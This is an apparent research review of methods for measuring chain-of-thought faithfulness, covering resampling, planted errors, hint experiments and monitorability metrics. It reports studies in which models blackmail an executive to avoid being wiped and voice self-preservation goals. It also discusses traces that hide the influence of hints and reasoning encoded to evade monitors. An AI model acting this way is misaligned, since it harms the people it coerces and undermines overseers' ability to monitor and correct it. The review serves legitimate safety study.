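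Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters in blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, where a model can use private information against someone. In the blackmail scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's trace that might discourage it from acting on the information. These raised doubts, ethical concerns or possible consequences, suggested an alternative or a pause, or questioned the current approach.

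The experimenters wrote some of the off-policy sentences, took others from different models' traces, and took the rest from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy version, they sampled a batch of possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning, a method they call resampling.

Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing the rate by up to 100% for some targets. The experimenters first used the five positions in each trace where changing the sentence had the most influence, but the pattern was similar at random positions.

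They also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. The table shows how often the model continued without acknowledging the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The last two columns come from a parallel test on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan changed |
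|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experimenters | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Other models | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But it changed its plan almost as often after off-policy sentences as after resampled ones, even though the off-policy ones hardly affected the final decision. Macar and colleagues write that models often ignore off-policy text or quickly overwrite it. These figures suggest that overwriting is more common, with the model changing course for a sentence or so and then returning to its original plan.

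A language model's next token depends only on the text so far, so a sentence has the same effect whether a person typed it or the model generated it. Resampled sentences must therefore work better than handwritten ones because their wording is different. A handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere in the reasoning. In one of the published examples, the model speculates that an executive's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds to that idea, and the model then turns to writing to the board.

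Sentences taken from the same model's other traces were in the model's own style, but they had no more effect than sentences from other models. Fitting the context therefore seems to matter more than matching the style. Choosing likely words was not enough either, because sentences chosen by an agent with access to the model's token probabilities were still less effective than resampled ones. Perhaps a person who carefully wrote a specific objection for each passage could match the effect of resampling.

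The mathematics results are less favourable to resampling. The model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, although resampled sentences still had the highest average effect, at 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. For example, "Check the multiplication" is useful at many points in a calculation.

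In the two decision-making scenarios, off-policy edits lowered the score and made the model seem less dependent on its reasoning than it was. Garcia's replacement sentence made the model seem more dependent than it was, because it disrupted the answer for reasons unrelated to the argument. The direction of the bias depends on whether the model ignores the strange text or is disrupted by it, and an experimenter who sees only the final answers can't easily tell which has happened.

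### Removed ideas that come back

A model can also undo a deletion by writing the deleted idea again later in the trace. Suppose a model chooses blackmail in 80% of runs when its trace contains a plan to do so, and in 20% when the plan never appears. If an experimenter deletes the plan and the model writes it again in three-quarters of the continuations, the model will still choose blackmail in 65% of runs. The experimenter would measure an effect of 15 percentage points, although the difference between having the plan and never having it is 60.

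Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is how hard it is to keep its content out of the trace. They have the model write a new continuation from the sentence's position and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, they count one round and resample from the new sentence's position. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the content stops reappearing.

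They then estimate the sentence's effect using only continuations from which its content has disappeared:

effect = D_KL[p(outcome | content absent from there on) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present)].

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the outcomes range from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

They applied this to four reasoning models, with 20 blackmail traces from each and 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had a tiny effect, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. When the experimenters replaced a sentence once without checking whether its content came back, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

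Keeping only continuations without the idea introduces a selection effect, much as keeping only correct answers does. If a model turns to a polite appeal for some other reason, it has no need to write a blackmail plan. The missing plan is then correlated with the absence of blackmail but did not cause it, so the measure may overstate the importance of planning sentences. This matters less for the self-preservation result, because such selection would tend to inflate an effect, and the measured effect was close to zero.

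### Errors that the model corrects

Planted mistakes lead to a different kind of repair, in which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, using GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all now obsolete. For each model, they took math problems it had solved with valid reasoning, changed a number in the trace, discarded everything after that number and had the model continue. Every original answer was correct, so a model that recovered from the error gave the same answer as before.

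How often this happened depended heavily on the size of the error. On GSM8K, Llama 3 recovered in 32% of cases when the experimenters raised a number by 1, and in 79% when they raised it by 101. In an adding-mistakes test, 68% of answers would therefore have counted as changed with the small error and 21% with the large one. The model, the problems and the positions of the errors were the same in both conditions, so this difference is not evidence of how faithful the original reasoning was.

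The surrounding text mattered too. GPT-4's results on GSM8K varied with how much evidence of the correct value the trace still contained:

| Altered number | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|
| A number that the model could copy from earlier text | 95% |
| A newly calculated value | 79% |
| A calculated value, altered in two places | 26% |

In a separate experiment, Yee and colleagues scrambled ten characters in the text before the error, which raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K from 70% to 99%. They had expected typos to make the model more likely to treat the trace as unreliable. Whatever the mechanism, a careless-looking edit would have lowered this model's faithfulness score to almost zero.

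Recovery is hard to interpret because it can be a sign of good reasoning or of ignoring the trace. In one problem, a 10-acre farm grows 5 tons of grapes per acre, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. The experimenters changed the 5 in the trace to a 7, but the model still multiplied 10 acres by 5 tons and correctly answered 100 barrels. It may have compared the 7 with the question and corrected the discrepancy, or it may have taken the 5 from the question and ignored the altered text. The test records an unchanged answer in both cases.

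The model's own text sometimes shows how it recovered from an error. Yee and colleagues had annotators label a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the correct value immediately afterwards. They labelled it unfaithful if the model gave the correct answer with no intelligible repair. With small errors on GSM8K, GPT-4 made a visible repair in 51% of cases and recovered without one in 28%. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 3% and 65%.

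When a model writes that an altered number is wrong and corrects it, it has clearly used the edited sentence, yet its unchanged answer counts towards a low faithfulness score. In silent recovery, the model reaches its original answer without mentioning the error, so the visible reasoning no longer supports the answer. The experimenter's edit caused that mismatch, which doesn't show that the original trace misrepresented how the model reached its answer.

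Yee and colleagues argue that visible and silent recoveries come from distinct mechanisms, because their experimental conditions affected the two differently. The evidence is mixed. Larger errors generally led GPT-4 to make more visible repairs and fewer silent ones, but in Llama 3 both became more common. Such differences show that the two behaviours can vary separately, but they don't establish what produces either one.

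A model can also correct only part of an inserted error. In another problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The experimenters changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123 in two places. The model used the false figure to calculate Daisy's amount, getting $173, but then used the correct $125 for Samantha in the final sum. It answered $398. The correct total is $400, and using the false figure throughout would have given $396. The test counts this as a changed answer, although the model corrected half of the error.

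Full recovery always lowers the change rate, so two experimenters could get very different scores for the same model because one planted subtler mistakes.

### Edits that models do not notice

If models recognised that someone had tampered with their traces, their answers might change because of the tampering itself. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested for such recognition in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* and found little of it in four open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They modified half of the traces, warned the models that this might have happened, and had them judge whether each trace was intact.

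The models were generally only slightly better than chance at detecting changes to a trace, and often not significantly so. On two of the three question sets, most results stayed near chance even when the experimenters had deleted the second half of the trace. Models also did poorly when the experimenters replaced the whole trace with one from another model. Without the warning, detection was no better than chance. The models judged other models' traces about as well as their own, so they do not seem to have special familiarity with their own reasoning.

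Finding the edit was harder still, unless it was obvious. Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had changed one step and what kind of change it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they located deleted or paraphrased steps in only a few percent. In a related detection test, accuracy fell below chance when the experimenters replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the preceding text.

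These results make it less likely that current intervention scores reflect models recognising a test and adjusting their behaviour. They are not conclusive, because Napa and colleagues ran each example once and their AIME set has only 30 problems. They also could not study proprietary frontier models, which they suspect would be the best at detecting edits, because the companies do not let outsiders insert text into those models' reasoning. They cite informal experiments by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) in which models rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice those that contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

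An edit can be off-policy without the model detecting it, so the findings do not show that the edits are harmless. By Macar and colleagues' definition, a trace from another model is off-policy if the model being tested would be unlikely to write it, and the models in this study mostly failed to identify such replacements. Text is off-policy when it is improbable given what comes before, whether or not the model can report that something is wrong. An improbable sentence alters the probabilities of everything that follows, even if the model never reports it.

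When given a wrong number, Claude 3 Opus usually still reached the correct answer without mentioning the error. Judged only by Napa and colleagues' detection test, the model might have appeared not to detect the edit, even though the size of the error clearly affected what it did next.

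## Whether dependence on the text is necessary or sufficient for faithfulness

If an experimenter removed every confound discussed so far, so that accuracy, sampling noise and odd wording no longer affected the change rate, the rate would correctly measure how much a model's answer depends on its trace. It would not necessarily measure faithfulness, because either dependence or faithfulness can occur without the other.

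### Two meanings of "necessary"

The word "necessary" is used in two different claims. The first is that the text was necessary for a particular answer, meaning that the model would have answered differently without it. An experimenter can check this by deleting the text and asking again. The second is that dependence is necessary for faithfulness, meaning that a trace can be faithful only if the answer depends on it. Such an experiment cannot settle this second claim, which requires an argument about what faithfulness is.

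*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) confuses necessary and sufficient conditions. It scores traces by removing steps, and calls a changed answer necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model with several ways of reaching an answer would fail the test even if it really reasoned. But a model that really reasons and still fails the test shows that a changed answer is not necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, one would need an unfaithful trace that passes.

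All four combinations are possible, at least in principle:

| | The answer depends on the text | The answer does not depend on the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model cannot add eight numbers at once, so it writes subtotals and adds those. | The model can add two numbers internally, by the same steps that it writes. |
| **Unfaithful** | A hint steers the reasoning towards B, and the reasoning leads the model to answer B. The trace never mentions the hint. | The model takes its answer straight from a hint and writes a derivation that has no effect. |

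Dependence on the text is not sufficient for faithfulness, as the case of the hint that steers the reasoning shows, and the two-number sum shows that it is not necessary either.

Both sums resemble examples that Lanham and colleagues give. In one, their largest model adds 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34 by writing the pair totals 181, 140, 79 and 92, then 492. In the other, it adds 264 and 964 by splitting 964 into 900 and 64, which gives 1164 and then 1228. A capable model could probably do the second sum without writing out any steps.

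*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) describes a case in which experimenters added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The model wrote several steps ending in 4, including some invented arithmetic, but an analysis of its internals found that those steps had little causal effect on the answer.

### A hint that works through the text

Macar and colleagues examined hints that influence the reasoning without appearing in it. They had DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answer each of a set of MMLU questions 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one that favoured a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They identified 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they hand-picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

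They then transplanted these traces into a prompt that contained the question but no hint. The model continued 100 times from the first sentence of the trace, then 100 times from the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers rose as the model received more of the trace, usually gradually and not in one jump, which suggests that the hint had influenced the reasoning and not only the final answer. The bias was subtle enough that the model did not immediately backtrack, even without the hint.

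The rise alone doesn't show that the hint put the bias into the text. Any trace that ends in a particular answer will tend to make that answer more likely as a model reads more of it, and Macar and colleagues chose these traces because they ended in the hinted answer. The last sentences may also name that answer. Comparing the hinted and unhinted conditions gives better evidence. The hint made the hinted answer more common, and across all their traces the word "Wait", which often marks a change of course, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers would show how much of the rise is due to the hint.

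Macar and colleagues describe "nudged reasoning", in which hidden information biases many small decisions, including which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The resulting sentences affect the answer, so a test of text dependence can give the trace a good score. But a reader still wouldn't learn from the trace that the hidden information, such as a professor's opinion, had changed the answer.

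In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. Models almost never mention such influences in their traces. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and Macar and colleagues report that the name affected which considerations the model wrote about. Someone who deleted the remark about being overqualified might well change the decision and conclude that this was the reason for it, without finding out that the name had made the remark more likely.

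Some recent metrics nevertheless treat dependence as sufficient for faithfulness. For one of its two metrics, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) minimally rewrites a model's explanation to support a different answer, then shows the rewritten version to the model in a new session. If the model switches to that answer, the metric counts the original explanation as faithful. A model that follows any explanation it receives would always pass, even if its original explanation concealed what had influenced it.

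*Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets a stricter condition by requiring the prompt to influence the answer through the chain of thought. The chain of thought must determine the answer, and the model must use it. This excludes the trigonometry case, where the hint bypassed the chain of thought. But if a hint affects the answer only by changing the reasoning, and the reasoning determines the answer, the chain of thought meets both requirements even if it never mentions the hint.

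### Wording that carries a hidden meaning

Encoded reasoning also misleads the reader even though the answer depends on the text. Suppose a model writes "thus" when it favours option C and "therefore" when it favours D, and later uses the word to choose. Deleting the sentence containing that word would change the answer, so the test would record dependence, but a reader would treat the two words as synonyms and not learn how the model chose.

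Lanham and colleagues suggest two ways RLHF could encourage a model to encode information in the phrasing of its reasoning. If training rewards correct answers but in effect penalises length, the model might do this to keep its reasoning short. It might also learn to disguise reasoning that training discourages. Their paraphrasing test found little sign of encoding. A truncation or deletion test could not have shown this, because encoded text affects the answer just as ordinary text does.

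Researchers can also train models to reason in a code. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one such model, with a published codebook for one of its tasks.

The style of a trace might also affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues mention the hypothesis that careful-sounding text improves answers because the model imitates a more careful writer, although they cite evidence against it from Wei and colleagues. If the hypothesis were true, deleting the text would lower accuracy even when the stated steps had nothing to do with the answer.

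Interventions on the model's internal state show roughly how far text edits can mislead. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) alters the internal state corresponding to a written step and predicts the answer that should result. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed this test, while 88.2% passed the usual text-editing test on the same items. The gap reached 20 percentage points on the easiest items. The 76.9% figure comes from a single layer of the network, so it may miss some steps that the model uses. Still, a changed answer after a text edit is weaker evidence than it seems, even for the claim that the model used the step's content.

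### When the model could reach the answer either way

The two-number sum is the main argument against treating dependence as necessary. It is a case of over-determination, in which either of two causes would have been enough to produce the effect. The argument has five premises:

1. A trace is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer.
2. The model can work out that 264 + 964 = 1228 without writing anything.
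3. Its internal calculation has the same steps as its trace: it adds 900 to 264, then adds 64.
4. The trace therefore describes the process correctly, whether the model uses its internal result or the written one.
5. Deleting the trace leaves the answer unchanged, because the internal calculation still gives 1228.

It follows that a trace can be faithful although the answer does not depend on it.

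The first premise is the usual definition, and the second is uncontroversial for easy sums. The fifth seems to hold when text is deleted. The effects of planted errors are less predictable, because a model can follow text that it doesn't need, as it did under chain-of-thought decomposition. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) draws the same distinction between needing the reasoning and being constrained by it.

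*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* generalises the point about deletion. If a model has k independent ways of reaching an answer, each sufficient on its own, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them. With two ways, at least one still works, so the answer need not change.

The third premise is the weakest. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59. The model combined features that work like a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", with others that calculate. A trace that added 6 and 9, carried the one and added the tens would reach the correct total of 95. The model would not need that trace, and the trace would be unfaithful because it describes a different procedure.

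The main objection is that even if the written steps match the internal ones, the match may be luck. Language models learn from many worked sums, so a model could write the standard method because that is how people write out sums, regardless of how it calculates. Such a trace might describe the calculation correctly without being a report of it. The defender of the argument therefore has to show separately that the written and internal steps agree. An unchanged answer is not evidence of this, because it would occur whether or not they agreed.

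The objection is right about the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the answer must depend on the text for the text to be faithful. Meeting the objection requires the text to depend on the internal process. If the model had calculated the sum differently, it should have written different steps. A thermometer is accurate because its reading depends on the temperature, even though changing the display doesn't warm the room. A chain of thought is more complicated because the model also reads what it has written and can use it, but its accuracy as a report still depends on whether the process shaped the text.

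In recent work, Wang, He and colleagues define faithfulness as a relation between how relevant information moves through the model's internal states and how the text gradually expresses it, and they look for this relation directly. Their definition does not require the answer to change when someone edits the text.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) comes closer to the separate proof that the argument needs. It identifies internal features shared by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its direct answers, then intervenes on them. The interventions had similar effects in both cases. When the model reasoned in writing, the shared features had on average 88% of the effect of all the features that predicted its answer. This suggests that step-by-step reasoning and direct answering use much of the same information, but they could still combine it differently, as the lookup and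 carrying methods do with the same two numbers.

There is also no agreed standard for how similar the process that produces the explanation must be to the one that produces the answer. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out that this problem would remain even if someone could inspect a model's internals. Different parameters may produce the answer and the explanation, and it is unclear how much they can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

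### Who treats dependence as a requirement

Bentham and colleagues report that Lanham and colleagues consider dependence on the chain of thought "necessary for faithfulness". This contradicts the original paper's caveat that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. The misreading is understandable, though, because Lanham and colleagues also call larger models "less faithful" when their answers change less often, so their main result depends on something close to that requirement.

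Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind, along with others such as those that edit the question, measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together) rather than faithfulness. All these tests compare outputs, and outputs can be consistent even if the model produces its answer and its explanation by separate internal processes. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests for the same models and data.

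They call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Yet their criticism of the planted-mistake test makes it hard to treat passing that test as necessary. In their example, the model writes that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. An experimenter changes the 6 to an 8, and the model still answers 6, which the test counts as unfaithful. They object that the test assumes the model needs the text, and so cannot distinguish faithfulness to the chain of thought from faithfulness to the question. A model that ignored the 8 and multiplied 1, 2 and 3 again would have followed the calculation in its original trace.

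Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It doesn't require editing the input by hand. If the model chose an answer mainly because of "professor" but the word contributed little to its explanation, the patterns would diverge. They claim only that this is a small step closer to the model's internals, and they call CC-SHAP a measure of consistency as well.

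Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if it is sound, complete and causally relevant, which makes dependence a requirement. They test relevance by replacing an assertion with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant and should not have been part of the justification. By that standard, the written steps of an easy sum fail whenever the model recalculates the answer, even if the steps describe the calculation accurately.

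This rule would be reasonable for a legal or medical justification, where readers may want the decision to rest on the stated grounds, but it is harder to defend as a condition on accurate description. The requirement of soundness raises a similar difficulty, because a trace that accurately records a misreading, as in the Huhulian example, is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not by Barez and colleagues'.

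Their broader thesis is that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and it doesn't depend on their view of easy sums. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way of interpreting the model. They also cite tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. These figures support their advice not to rely on a chain of thought without further checks, whichever definition of faithfulness one prefers.

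### Whether a trace must mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many parts of the network, and a short text has to leave most of it out. They do not claim that all traces are faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. Three small models answered questions with three types of hint: a professor's opinion, the answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced those traces with three dots and left the hint in the prompt. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. When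 they repeated the test with two larger models, up to 72% of answers changed, depending on the setting. With the metadata hint, the larger models changed almost no answers, except for Qwen3-32B on one dataset.

They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every small model and task. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two datasets and smaller for Gemma-3-4B on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. With the metadata hint, the traces from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, made the hinted answer less likely.

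These results are good evidence against one explanation for why traces omit the hint, namely that the model takes its answer from the hint and writes reasoning that has no influence on the answer. They do not establish faithfulness, because they measure only whether the answer depends on the text. Macar and colleagues also found that an unmentioned hint acts through the trace, much the same result, and treated it as a form of unfaithfulness. If the model copied its answer from the end of the trace, that would also add to the indirect effect, even if the preceding reasoning did nothing.

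The two pairs of findings agree, so the dispute is about what a trace has to include. A trace that omits the professor may correctly describe how the model argued for B, but it misleads a reader who wants to know why the model chose B when it would otherwise have chosen A.

Zaman and Srivastava give another argument that the models leave hints out for lack of space. They sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. It rose little with the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady increase as a sign of incompleteness, and the differences between hints as evidence that the metric doesn't just reflect occasional faithful traces.

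The formula makes both patterns less informative than they appear. The chance of finding at least one mention cannot fall as k grows. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its traces, the figure at k = 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. At 0.2%, it would be about 0.03. A difference in how often models mention each kind of hint could therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat ones. Also, a reader who sees only one trace does not benefit from a mention in another.

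The paper's authors acknowledge other weaknesses. The language model they used to detect mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so it missed most of the mentions in the traces they checked. Their conclusions held when they repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests using only traces without any hint words. They also concede that a model may follow several routes to an answer and write down only one. Their metric cannot distinguish this from a single route described incompletely.

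### Needing the text and monitoring it

People who monitor a model for harmful plans may not need a complete account of its reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments suggesting that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist similarly complains in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that people go from "traces are not always accurate" to "there is no point in reading them".

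For monitoring, it matters whether the model needs the text to carry out a task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make this point in the title of their paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

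The idea is that a model can do only a limited number of sequential operations before it produces each token. If a plan requires a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor could find them in the text. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* used this to question how much the hint experiments show. Taking an answer from a hint requires so little reasoning that the model can do it without writing anything down, but working out how to deceive its developers without getting caught might be too complicated to do that way.

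On this view, a low change rate is informative even if the trace is accurate. It shows that the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor could miss a harmful version of the task. High accuracy without a trace is a warning for the same reason. A model's successor may also be able to do internally what the model could do only in writing, so developers would have to repeat the test for each new model.

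A model can depend on text that a monitor can't understand. It might write its trace in a code, and the résumé experiment shows that the text can matter without revealing what influenced it. The argument that dependence helps monitoring is strongest for complicated plans whose steps have to appear somewhere, and weakest for simple preferences that affect which steps the model writes.

### Which steps matter and which steps look important

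A monitor also has to decide which sentences to take seriously. Du and colleagues tested whether the text shows this. They define a step's importance as its advantage, the amount by which adding it raises the probability that the model ends up with its original answer:

advantage = P(same answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(same answer | trace before the step).

Each probability is an estimate from 50 continuations that the model generated from that point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, and the probability did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look similar, but only the second led the model to find a sign error.

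Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps from Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, met this standard. They then asked other models to find those steps from the text. The best judge they tested without extra training, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored one-ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the labels. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces with correct answers. Larger judges might do better, since performance improved with size among judges without extra training.

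The same method detected at least one consequential step in 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's thinking-mode traces on 100 moral dilemmas, but in only 15% when the prompt included a cue suggesting the answer. In most of the cued cases, the outcome was predictable before the model began to write.

A model may still need its reasoning when the outcome is predictable, because it was free to write more in each of the 50 continuations. Suppose a model always adds the eight numbers correctly when it can write subtotals, and never when it has to answer immediately. Every step would have an advantage of zero, but early answering would show that the model depends on the text. Du and colleagues give a similar example with a logical expression, where a step can be logically required but have no advantage.

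This also weakens one of their conclusions. When they turned on thinking mode, the share of traces with a high probability of success throughout rose from 24% to 61%, and they infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it started writing. The result fits equally well with a model that had solved none of the problems in advance but could reliably solve them in writing.

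Their finding about judges is not direct evidence of unfaithfulness either. The sentence about checking the setup may have correctly described what the model was doing at that point, even though the check found nothing. A trace can describe every step accurately without showing which steps determined the answer.

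## Checking the metrics on cases where the truth is known

Experimenters could test a metric on a set of explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful, by checking whether the faithful ones score higher. No such set exists for ordinary traces, which is why *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* describes existing metrics as only proxies. Experimenters can instead use human labels, or control what a model knows so that only one of two explanations can be right.

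### The share of pairs in the right order

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares metrics for judging an older form of explanation, which scores each word of an input by its importance to the model's decision. The metrics disagreed. Among four sets of importance scores for one film review, the set that one metric ranked first came last on another.

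To decide between metrics, Chan and colleagues defined the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v),

where u and v are two explanations of the same decision. A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that always gets the order backwards has 0. Guessing gives 0.5, provided that the two scores are never equal.

Estimating this probability requires pairs whose true order is known, and Chan and colleagues acknowledged the paradox of needing them while people still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. They settled for pairs whose order was very likely. For u they used importance scores from established methods that query the model or examine its gradients, and for v they used random numbers. They proved that if each pair has less than a probability ε of being in the wrong order, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true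 one. The reason is simple. If a share δ of the pairs is in the wrong order, then

measured diagnosticity = (1 − δ)D + δD′,

where D′ is how often the metric scores u higher on those pairs. Neither D nor D′ can be below 0 or above 1, so the error is at most δ.

The best metrics in their comparison removed the important words, or kept only those words, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. But the test only requires real explanations to outscore random numbers, so a metric could pass it and still be unable to rank two sensible explanations. The method also doesn't transfer well to chains of thought, because random text isn't a meaningful explanation of anything.

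### Two reasons for one answer

Zaman and Srivastava replaced the random explanations with plausible ones that should be wrong for a particular model. They call their method Causal Diagnosticity. Take the question of whether Rihanna is a singer:

1. The experimenters make two edited versions of a model. In one, Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other she is a lawyer.
2. Both versions should now answer no, but for different reasons.
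3. The experimenters give the first version the explanation that Rihanna is a researcher and, separately, the explanation that she is a lawyer. They count the first explanation as faithful to this version and the second as unfaithful.
4. They calculate the metric for both. It succeeds on this pair if the researcher explanation has the higher score.

In the main experiments, the edit was only a sentence in the prompt that stated the new fact and asked the model to use it. This sentence stayed in the prompt throughout the test. As a check, the researchers also used MEMIT, which changes the model's parameters.

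They applied the procedure to four tasks. The Rihanna question is an example of the fact-checking task. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with Tonga or France, after an edit has given France a different capital. The edited model can still explain its answer by saying that Paris is a city in France, but no longer by saying that Paris is the capital. In object counting, the model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. If an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still two. The multi-hop task uses questions that require several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The answer is still yes if an edit changes the number of Khan's children from sixteen to seven or eleven.

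The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with explanations that the experimenters wrote or generated themselves. Early answering cut off a third of the explanation. Filler tokens replaced each character with three dots. Adding mistakes used a smaller model to change one word to its opposite. These three metrics give a higher score when the answer's probability changes more, while paraphrasing gives a higher score when it changes less. The table gives the preprint's diagnosticity scores, with Qwen first and Gemma second. The averages in the last column are calculated from those scores.

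| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 | 0.46 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 | 0.49 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 | 0.55 |
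| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 | 0.56 |

The analogy and counting tasks had 1,000 questions each, so a score of 0.5 there has a standard error of about 0.016. Gemma's 0.266 for filler tokens on object counting is therefore too far below 0.5 to be explained by sampling error. For that model and task, the metric usually failed to score the faithful explanation higher. The multi-hop task had only 200 questions, and no metric was significantly better than chance on it.

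Paraphrasing exceeds 0.5 in all eight cases, but significantly in only five. Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless write that no metric exceeds 0.5 across all models and tasks.

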